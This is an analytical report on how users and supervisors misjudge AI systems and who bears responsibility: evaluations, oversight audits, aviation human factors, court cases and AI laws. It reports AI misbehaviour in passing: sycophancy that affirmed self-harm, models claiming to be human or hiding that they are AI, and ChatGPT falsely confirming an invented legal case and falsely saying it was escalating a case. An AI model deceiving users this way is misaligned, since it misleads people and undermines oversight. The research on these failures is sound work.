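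| Wrong answers that users notice | 45 | 5 |
| Wrong answers that users act on | 5 | 45 |

Models A and B get the same score on the accuracy test, although users of Model B act on nine times as many mistakes. A model with a higher score could even be worse than Model A. If Model C made only 30 mistakes but users noticed just three, they would act on 27. If a company replaced Model A with Model C because of its 97% accuracy, users would act on more than five times as many mistakes as before.

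Bean and colleagues' medical trial found a gap of this kind. The models did far better on their own than people did with their help. False beliefs probably explain only a small part of that difference, but testing only the models would not have revealed the gap.

Critics could reply that researchers only need better tests of the model. Without recruiting any users, they can check whether a model sounds unsure when it is likely to be wrong, or whether it flatters people. The case of GPT-4o partly supports this reply. According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI's evaluations in April 2025 reportedly failed to identify that the model was excessively sycophantic, and the model went on to affirm unhealthy behaviour in some users, including self-harm. But sycophancy is a behaviour of the model, and researchers have since measured it directly in many models. The failure therefore shows that OpenAI's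 tests were incomplete, not that finding the problem required studying users' beliefs.

However, researchers need to study people to know which tests of the model to run. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no clear effect of a human name and a chatty tone on whether people overrate a chatbot's competence, though a developer might reasonably have expected one. Researchers can also misjudge what users will ask. Earlier tests of whether models disclose that they are AI mostly used questions such as "Are you a robot?" When AISI asked 784 people how they would find out whether they were talking to an AI, only 31% of their attempts were that direct. Others asked "Are you married?" or requested a cupcake recipe to see whether the other party would oblige. Even people's direct questions were much more varied than machine-written ones.

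Once researchers know which behaviours mislead people, they can test for those behaviours automatically, so the claim that tests of model behaviour miss users' mistakes is too strong. Researchers would still need to repeat the human studies from time to time, because the products and people's expectations of them change.

Safety researchers already run experiments on people for other purposes. In an uplift study, they compare how well people do a dangerous task, such as planning a biological attack, with and without an AI system. These studies would be more informative if researchers also asked participants which answers they believed, because a would-be attacker who can't tell a model's good instructions from its bad ones may get less help from it than its accuracy suggests.

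### People who supervise AI systems

False beliefs about an AI system matter most for safety when they are held by people whose job is to catch its mistakes. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* argues that the safety of advanced AI increasingly depends on people's ability to audit models before release, monitor them in use and investigate incidents. The 2,784 people who labelled data were doing a simple version of this work, and their opinion of AI was linked to how many of its errors they corrected.

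Supervisors need to know when a system is likely to fail, or they will check the wrong things. They also need an accurate idea of its goals. A supervisor who thinks all of an agent's false statements are innocent mistakes may check a random sample of its reports, when she should concentrate on the jobs it reports as finished.

In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) use the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer signs off on an AI's work but lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge it. They point out that a high approval rate could mean either that the AI is very good or that the reviewer isn't really checking. One of their suggestions is to plant errors and count how many the reviewer finds.

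The count also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors got through. Suppose a reviewer checks 1,000 of an agent's actions and rejects 12 that really were wrong. Her employer has also planted 20 bad actions, of which she catches six, or 30%. If the planted errors are about as hard to spot as the real ones, then:

Real errors ≈ 12 ÷ 0.30 = 40

She therefore missed about 28 bad actions. Without the planted errors, her employer would have seen only that she approved nearly everything. The test doesn't show why she missed errors, so her employer would also have to ask how reliable she thought the agent was.

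Some researchers also argue that relying on AI could weaken people's decision-making skills, which could impair their ability to oversee AI systems in critical sectors. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this possibility highly speculative. Supervisors' beliefs are worth studying regardless, because a single reviewer with a false belief can already approve a dangerous action. Supervision is also becoming harder to understand because, as Casper and colleagues note, leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI. The people in charge therefore need accurate beliefs about both the system doing the checking and the system being checked.

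### Whether better systems will solve the problem

Ibrahim and colleagues argue that progress in AI makes it more important to measure overreliance, because the errors that remain will be more convincing and people will still have to supervise AI for legal and social reasons. They are responding to the objection that the problem might go away without intervention, since people who trust AI systems will be wrong less often as those systems make fewer mistakes.

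Total harm can fall even when errors become harder to notice. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 wrong answers in 1,000 and users notice 60 of them, which leaves 40 unnoticed. A better chatbot gives only ten wrong answers in 1,000, but they are so convincing that users notice none, so the number of unnoticed errors still falls from 40 to ten. Total harm would rise only if people used the new chatbot more than four times as much, relied on it for decisions in which a mistake did more than four times as much harm, or did some combination of the two.

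People give more important work to AI systems that have served them well, which could lead them to rely on those systems too much. Kasneci and Kasneci describe a growing "calibration debt", in which reliance rises faster than the evidence justifies because serious failures are too rare to correct it. They present this as a possible mechanism and do not measure it. Experiments by Jones and colleagues give it some support, because participants who had confirmed that an adviser's earlier answers were all correct were especially likely to accept its final, wrong answer.

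Improving AI systems also does little to correct users' beliefs about what those systems are permitted to do. A user who wrongly expects an agent to ask before acting is in more danger if the agent is more capable, because it can do more before she notices. Underestimation may become more common, because people who formed their opinion of AI from an old product will be further out of date. The objection is therefore much weaker for mistakes about agents than for ordinary factual errors.

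### What "safety" covers

In a narrow sense, AI safety means preventing severe harm from what a model does by itself or helps a malicious person do. Companies' safety frameworks, which set out the dangers that would lead them to add safeguards or hold back a model, mostly use this sense. The *International AI Safety Report* compares frameworks from 12 developers, which focus on biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that can automate AI research or escape human control. None lists overreliance as a risk, though a few cover related risks. For example, Google's includes harmful manipulation, and Cohere's covers harm from ordinary use, such as insecure code.

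Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, define safety more broadly. In UniSC's *Safety at risk as people cling to five comforting AI myths*, Paul Salmon, a professor of human factors, argues that AI is one part of a system that also includes people, organisations and procedures. Safety depends on how these parts interact. Suppose a hospital pump delivers exactly the dose a nurse enters, but its display makes milligrams easy to confuse with micrograms. An engineer would find this hazard only by studying the pump and the nurse together.

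Summer Yue's lost emails were a safety failure under the wider meaning of "safety", whether the cause was the agent, its permissions or what she expected of it. Under the narrow meaning, her expectations were not part of the safety problem. People who disagree about this may agree on what happened, what caused it and how to prevent it, and differ only on what "safety" means.

Calling misperception a safety problem can still affect what companies do. Kasneci and Kasneci insist that overreliance is "a safety problem, not a UX problem", where UX means user experience. A design team's name would hardly matter if the team tested users' beliefs thoroughly and could delay a launch over bad results. But many design teams aim to satisfy users, and satisfaction can be misleading. Naveed and Fain's users were less satisfied with the chatbot that put accuracy first, so a team that relied on their ratings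 would have rejected it. A safety team has a clearer reason to choose the more accurate version even if users like it less.

User misperception can belong to both AI safety and human-computer interaction, just as cybersecurity researchers study both software and the people who click on bad links. Those who call it human-computer interaction under another name are right about where the expertise lies. Researchers in that field and in psychology developed most of the methods for measuring reliance, and Ibrahim and colleagues draw on their work openly. Safety researchers would waste time reinventing those methods.

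Others argue that technical work won't achieve much because the real solutions lie in education, regulation and institutions. Ibrahim and colleagues agree that these matter but say that regulators can't enforce rules effectively without precise measures of when people overrely on AI. A rule about overreliance does need such measures, but some useful rules don't. For example, a regulator can enforce a requirement that chatbots identify themselves as AI by questioning the chatbots, though RealityTest suggests that the result would depend heavily on which questions the regulator asked.

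### Competition with catastrophic risks

The most serious objection to widening AI safety is that its researchers have more urgent work. Casper and colleagues warn that a major biological attack carried out with AI's help may be possible within months or years. Compared with that, a student's misplaced trust in a chatbot's physics answer looks trivial. Ibrahim and colleagues answer three objections, but not this one.

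Research on user misperception doesn't necessarily take people away from other safety work. A psychologist who tests how users interpret chatbots' answers would probably not otherwise be designing defences against pathogens. But the two kinds of research can compete for funding, managers' attention and the limited time before a model's release.

Whether a user's mistake about an AI system belongs in AI safety research should depend on what the mistake could lead to. A supervisor's false belief about an agent that can attack computer systems is part of the catastrophic risk, because human review is one of the safeguards against such attacks. A user's false belief that a chatbot is impartial about his quarrel is closer to a consumer protection problem. A budget for catastrophic risks could reasonably fund research on supervisors, while research on everyday users would need to be justified by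 how many people it could help.

This supports studying users' beliefs alongside the behaviour of models, but not Ibrahim and colleagues' proposal to make overreliance central to all research on LLMs. Defending that proposal would require comparing it with other uses of the same money and people, a comparison their paper doesn't include.

### What institutes and developers do now

International reviews already treat the subject as part of AI safety. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes overreliance and emotional dependence as risks to human autonomy. Its suggested remedies include helping people form accurate expectations of a system and holding "reliance drills", in which an organisation tests whether its staff depend on AI too much. Casper and colleagues, who drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, list preventing and measuring sycophancy as a priority. They also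 want real-world trials of chatbots' effects on mental health that start small and expand gradually, as drug trials do. These recommendations don't show how much of the research anyone has done.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists human influence among the areas in which the institute had tested models over two years, along with cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and autonomous behaviour. But of the roughly 40 posts on AISI's blog between January and late October 2026, only two were labelled "Human Influence". One presented RealityTest, and the other reported that the way people phrase their messages affects how sycophantic a model is. Many more were about cyberattacks or agents that break rules. Blog posts are a crude measure of effort, but these don't suggest that research on users is crowding out work on catastrophic risks.

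Developers' published rules about honesty are poor evidence of what models will tell users, because models don't reliably follow them. In *Is This a Bot?*, Wynne writes that developers' specifications for model behavior agree with European and American disclosure rules that people should know when they are talking to an AI. Wynne tested eight leading models, and all of them hid that they were AI when a business's instructions told them to. Seven claimed to be human without any such instruction when this helped them complete a task.

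OpenAI has published an estimate of how many users may be unusually attached to ChatGPT, and researchers at Anthropic have rated conversations with Claude for attachment and dependence. These figures don't measure how many of those users are mistaken about the chatbot. In CIP's international survey, 27.6% of people said they would rely on an AI for emotional support if it worked, even if they knew the support wasn't "genuine". Someone who does this knowingly may become too dependent, but reminding them that the chatbot is a machine would not correct a misunderstanding. To find out which attached users hold false beliefs, a developer would have to compare what those users expect the chatbot to do, such as alert someone if they are in danger, with what it does.

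## The objection that this is the user's problem

A developer could agree that many users misunderstand its chatbot but say that correcting them is someone else's job. People who take this view may be making any of four claims: that adults who have been warned are responsible for checking what they use, that the remedy is education rather than engineering, that developers can't control what people believe, and that correcting people's beliefs, especially about minds, is paternalistic. These claims are independent, and some are stronger than others.

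### Adults who have had a warning

Only the user knows what she will do with an answer. She might use the same sentence about a drug to answer a pub quiz question or to choose a dose, and the developer often can't tell which. If she knows that the chatbot makes mistakes and skips checking its answer to save time, she has made a choice, and it seems unfair to hold someone else responsible for the result. Holding developers responsible for every such choice could also lead them to withdraw answers that careful users value.

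This objection is persuasive when the user knows what to check and can check it quickly, but a general warning doesn't identify the doubtful answers. Suppose a chatbot gives her 100 answers, of which five are wrong, and each takes four minutes to check. She would need 400 minutes to find all five, or 80 minutes per mistake. If the product marked 20 answers as doubtful, including four of the five wrong ones, she could find those four in 80 minutes, or 20 minutes each. The developer can therefore make it much easier for her to find mistakes.

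A product can also contradict its own warning, as ChatGPT did when it told Allan Brooks that it was escalating his case. A warning to the user doesn't protect other people, such as the opposing party who has to answer a brief full of invented cases and never agreed to take that risk.

The claim is still right about many professionals. Someone who has a specific warning, the skill to check and a duty to other people can't pass that duty to a software company.

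### Education instead of engineering

A lesson about chatbots could help a student with every product she uses later, including models that anyone can download and alter, while a company's redesign helps only its own customers. Lessons would therefore be the better investment if they worked well enough.

Military aviation offers a test of this idea, because its pilots had far more training than chatbot users are likely to get. During the Second World War, well-trained crews kept crashing B-17 bombers on landing, although the aircraft were working as designed. Walsh (2022), in *How Psychologists Helped Make Today's Planes Safer*, describes how the psychologist Alphonse Chapanis found the reason. The controls for the landing gear and the wing flaps were side by side and almost identical, so pilots under stress often retracted the wheels when they meant to raise the flaps. Pilots of the C-47,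 whose two controls were further apart and worked differently, did not make this mistake. Chapanis attached a small rubber-tyred wheel to one lever and a wedge to the other, and the confusion almost disappeared.

In 1947 Paul Fitts and Richard Jones studied 460 errors that pilots had made with aircraft controls. They noted that engineers usually took responsibility for mechanical failures, while the people in charge of selecting and training pilots took responsibility for pilots' errors. The claim about education would divide the work on AI in much the same way. Fitts and Jones rejected that division, arguing that "a great many accidents result directly from the manner in which equipment is designed". Nearly all pilots, whatever their experience or skill, reported sometimes making errors with the controls.

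Their companion study, Aero Medical Laboratory's *Psychological Aspects of Instrument Display* (1947), is closer to misperception because it concerns what pilots believed about their aircraft. It analyses 270 errors in reading instruments. In 36 of them, someone misread the altimeter by 1,000 feet. In another 25, or 9%, pilots trusted an instrument that was broken or working improperly, and the study recommended finding ways to show that an instrument had failed. A chatbot that answers confidently when its web search is off presents users with a similar problem.

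These studies collected errors that pilots remembered, so they can't show how often each kind occurred or what share of accidents design caused. Fitts and Jones thought proper design could eliminate most reading errors, but only after a great deal of research. The stronger evidence is the contrast between the B-17 and the C-47, and what happened when Chapanis changed the levers.

Experience can even cause mistakes when products differ. TIME's *Right Pew, Wrong Church* describes a copilot who had flown many hours in DC-4s and was now in a Constellation. When the pilot ordered "Flaps up", the copilot reached for where the flap lever is in a DC-4 and raised the wheels while the aircraft was taxiing. Similarly, someone who has learned that one AI agent always asks before it sends a message could wrongly assume that another will too.

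John Enders of the Flight Safety Foundation told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that America's air safety board had once seen human factors as "excuses for incompetence and such". But official bodies came to study design as a cause of error, as in the Civil Aeronautics Board's *Aircraft Design-Induced Pilot Error* (1967). Still, after four fatal crashes of Boeing 727s within five months, the Civil Aeronautics Board attributed one of them to the pilot and found no design deficiencies in the aircraft, according to TIME's *The 727 Cleared*.

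Fitts and Jones's categories of pilot error only partly fit other machines. *Fitts and Jones' Analysis of Pilot Error* (1989) applied them to cars and computers. The categories for operating the wrong control fit fairly well, but those for misreading instruments fit less well. AI researchers can use the same method, collecting mistakes and looking for what the product contributed, but they will have to compile their own list.

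Users still need education about products that nobody is going to redesign, just as training is still part of aviation safety. After a crew in Detroit skipped a checklist, forgot to set the flaps and crashed, the safety board called for better pilot training. The history is evidence only against using education as a reason to leave a confusing product unchanged.

### What developers cannot control

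Developers don't control the news stories and older products that shape people's expectations, or the instructions that other businesses add to a model. Two users can also read the same reply in opposite ways. It would be unreasonable to hold a developer responsible for a belief that it did not cause and could not change.

A developer can influence what users believe without determining it. It chooses what the product is called, what the advertisements promise, how permission prompts are worded and, to a large extent, what the chatbot tells people about itself. Meta could make the permission prompt clearer, even though it couldn't control what Matt Robb believed about his agent's permissions.

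European law already treats some of these choices as the company's responsibility. Under the EU's AI Act, a system's "intended purpose" includes the uses its provider describes in promotional and sales materials (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The Act also defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which covers unintended uses that may result from predictable human behaviour. A company that advertised a chatbot as a therapist would therefore find it hard to argue that therapy was never its purpose.

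The claim does limit what anyone can ask of developers. Developers can test what users believe and remove the causes of error they find, but they can't promise that every user's beliefs will be true. They also bear little responsibility when a false belief began elsewhere, the product did nothing to encourage it, and reasonable testing would not have revealed it.

### Correcting people's beliefs as paternalism

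Adults are entitled to beliefs that other people think are foolish. The case for leaving them alone is especially strong for beliefs about AI consciousness, because specialists disagree about it. A company that trained its chatbot to insist that it feels nothing would be promoting one side of an open question to millions of people, perhaps for commercial reasons. A widower who talks to a companion chatbot every evening may also value the conversation more than an accurate understanding of the chatbot.

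John Stuart Mill opposed paternalism but made an exception for people who don't know the danger they are in. In *On Liberty* (1859), he imagined a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, an officer may pull him back without really infringing his liberty, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. If there is time, Mill thought the man should usually get a warning and then decide for himself. By this reasoning, telling a user that her chatbot can't contact an ambulance respects her choices, since she presumably wants to know. Cutting off her conversation after an hour because someone else thinks it is bad for her is much harder to defend.

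A developer doesn't stay neutral by saying nothing, either. If a chatbot tells the widower that it missed him all day, the product has already given him a reason to believe it can miss him. Removing that line would remove an influence on him rather than override a belief he had reached alone.

The objection from paternalism still succeeds against some proposals. Developers shouldn't try to settle whether machines can be conscious by training a chatbot to confidently claim or deny that it has feelings. They also have little reason to keep interrupting adults who know what the product does and enjoy it anyway, like the people in CIP's survey who would knowingly accept emotional support that wasn't "genuine". Children are different because societies already limit their choices to protect them.

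### Principles for dividing responsibility

Four principles can help to divide what remains between users and companies.

Foreseeability is about who could have expected the mistake. A developer with logs of a million conversations may know that users expect an agent to wait for approval, while each user discovers the mistake only once. Control is about who could have changed the outcome, by changing the product or using it differently.

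The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) for placing the cost of accidents on whoever can avoid them most cheaply. A related test comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who in 1947 considered who was to blame for the loss of a barge. On his test, a party is careless if it fails to take a precaution when:

B < P × L

B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose ten million people use a tax chatbot, and one in 10,000 of them will lose $5,000 by misunderstanding which taxes it covers. The expected loss is $0.50 per user, or $5 million in all. Each user could avoid the mistake by spending $2 worth of time reading the official guidance, and the company could prevent it for everyone with a clearer first screen that costs $2 million.

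A user can reasonably skip a $2 check that would prevent an expected loss of $0.50, but the company is careless not to spend $2 million to prevent losses of $5 million. But a lawyer should look up her citations if she thinks there is a one-in-20 chance that her brief cites an invented case and the penalty would be $5,000. Her expected loss is $250, and the check would take $50 worth of her time.

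Profit is the weakest of the four principles, since users also gain from a product. It matters most when a company earns money from users' mistake, as when customers pay more for a tool because they wrongly think it checks its own work. Making such a company pay for the harm counters its incentive to leave the mistake uncorrected.

The principles can assign responsibility to different people, and sometimes more than one of them should act. Unlike shares of damages, duties to prevent harm don't have to add up to 100%. A lawyer's full duty to check her citations doesn't reduce a developer's duty to stop its product from presenting false ones as real.

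### How courts have divided it

Courts have put most responsibility on the user when the user was a professional. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wrote a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up, and his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it without checking them. Schwartz had never used ChatGPT before and testified that he thought it was something like a "super search engine". Judge Castel (2023), in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions*, saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that lawyers must ensure their filings are accurate.

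Schwartz had a false belief, but he also had evidence against it. He knew of free websites that display a decision when someone enters its citation, and he had looked for one of the cases and failed to find it. He asked ChatGPT whether that case was real, and it replied that the case "does indeed exist". His accounts of when he asked were inconsistent. In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc* (2023), Castel found that both lawyers had acted in bad faith and ordered them and their firm to jointly pay $5,000. He wrote that the record would look quite different if they had admitted the problem early. OpenAI was not a party, so the case did not test whether a developer shares responsibility when its product makes up cases and then falsely confirms that they exist.

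A Canadian tribunal divided responsibility the opposite way in a case involving an ordinary customer. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Moffatt that a reduced bereavement fare could be claimed within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it did not give the discount after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's answer. Rivers (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, called this "a remarkable submission" and held that customers did not have to check one part of a company's website against another.

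Rivers ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The four principles support the result. Air Canada knew its own policy, controlled the chatbot and could correct it cheaply. After Moffatt complained, it said it had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot. But this was a small claim before a tribunal, and the law scholar Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, thought the decision analysed the problem only superficially. The decision is a weak precedent for a general-purpose chatbot, whose developer can't know the right answer to every question.

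A jury divided the blame for a fatal crash in Florida. According to Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技's report *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, in April 2019 when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car went through a stop sign and a red light at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

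The parties dispute whether McGee misunderstood the system. The plaintiffs say that Tesla misled him about the safety of "Autopilot" and that the car had defects (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). Tesla says that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). Because the plaintiffs allege both deception and defects, the 33% figure doesn't show how much blame the jury assigned to the name or to any false belief.

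The appeal was still pending in November 2026. Three state attorneys general want the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, because they fear that large awards will discourage useful inventions. A manufacturers' association says the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that liability gives companies an incentive to make safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Liability could both discourage useful inventions and make products safer, and which effect is larger depends on whether companies can tell in advance what the law expects of them.

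### The wrongful-death suits

The plainest statement of the objection comes from lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had discussed suicidal thoughts with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI over his death. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused it. Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*, reports that the company blamed his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of the product, among other things. It pointed out that its terms forbid asking for advice about self-harm and tell users not to rely on its output as "a sole source of truth or factual information". It also said that he had first had suicidal thoughts at 11, and had told ChatGPT that people he turned to for help ignored him.

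Some of these defences are stronger than others. If he was already ill and other people missed his appeals for help, that bears directly on what caused his death. The terms of use are a weaker defence because, as the family's lawyer pointed out, a rule against a conversation does little if the product still allows it. OpenAI also cannot easily say it was unforeseeable that a distressed teenager would confide in a chatbot, since it had already written a rule about this. After the suit, OpenAI stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with users under 18. This shows the company had some control over these conversations, but not that using it earlier would have saved him.

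Character.AI used a different defence when it was sued over the death of a 14-year-old who had become attached to one of its characters, arguing that the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case on that ground. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, leaving the question unresolved.

Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal judge let another suit continue, over Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. The judge ruled only that his estate's suit could proceed alongside a state suit over his mother's death, not on whether OpenAI was at fault. LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026) reports that Mathias's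 parents sued in October 2026, alleging that OpenAI was able to flag dangerous conversations or restrict users but failed to step in. Their argument rests on OpenAI's control over the service, so it doesn't require them to prove that Mathias believed anything false about ChatGPT.

### Duties set by statute

Legislators have begun to give companies duties that apply before anyone is hurt. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to tell people when they are dealing with a chatbot or similar system, unless this is obvious from the context. Mondaq's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rule addresses the belief that a chatbot is a person, but it doesn't help users who know it is a program and overestimate its abilities.

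The EU AI Act's duty to teach people about AI became weaker in July 2026. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. The European Commission proposed to drop this duty and shift responsibility to itself and the member states, but legislators kept a softer version, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Companies must now take measures to support literacy but need not achieve a particular result. The duty covers staff and others who operate AI on a company's behalf, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), so it gives the public no right to be taught.

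The Act comes closest to addressing overreliance in its rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of the tendency to rely on them too much. But the July amendments postponed the high-risk rules. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products.

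Some American states have laws specifically about companion chatbots. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a companion is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. If operators know that a user is a minor, they must by default remind the user at least every three hours that the companion is artificial and suggest a break. They must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires a similar procedure and regular reminders for users of any age. Both laws focus more on whether users know a companion is artificial than on what they expect it to do, although a teenager who knows he is talking to software may still expect it to call for help.

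### Three cases

Suppose a structural engineer asks a chatbot for the load limit of a steel beam. Her firm has warned her that the chatbot makes up figures, and the approved table is on her shelf. She uses the chatbot's number, which is wrong, and the firm has to rebuild a balcony. Most of the responsibility is hers and the firm's. She could foresee the error and could have prevented it in two minutes, whereas no developer can yet remove every wrong number, and the firm charges for her judgment. If the chatbot had falsely said that it copied the figure from the approved table, the developer would deserve a larger share of the responsibility, but the engineer would still have had a duty to check the table.

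A lonely 15-year-old talks to a companion chatbot every night. It has told him that it will always keep him safe, and he takes this to mean that it will alert someone if he is in danger, which it can't do. The company can foresee this misunderstanding from what the chatbot says. It could build the alert or correct the promise, and it can correct the promise without telling him what to believe about the chatbot's feelings. His parents may not know about the conversations, and he has little reason to doubt what he hears. If the company earns more when he keeps talking, that is a further reason to hold it responsible. The company bears most of the responsibility for his false belief, although other causes would matter in deciding who was to blame if he came to harm.

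A shopkeeper buys a bookkeeping program called AutoAudit and assumes that it checks her accounts for errors. It only sorts receipts, as stated on page nine of the manual. She files a tax return with a mistake in it and has to pay a fine. She could have read the manual, but the company chose a name that suggests checking, gains customers from that impression, and could have prevented the same mistake for every customer by changing the name or putting one plain sentence on the first screen. The company should therefore bear most of the fine. Her share would grow if the program had warned her that it had not checked the figures and she had filed the return anyway.
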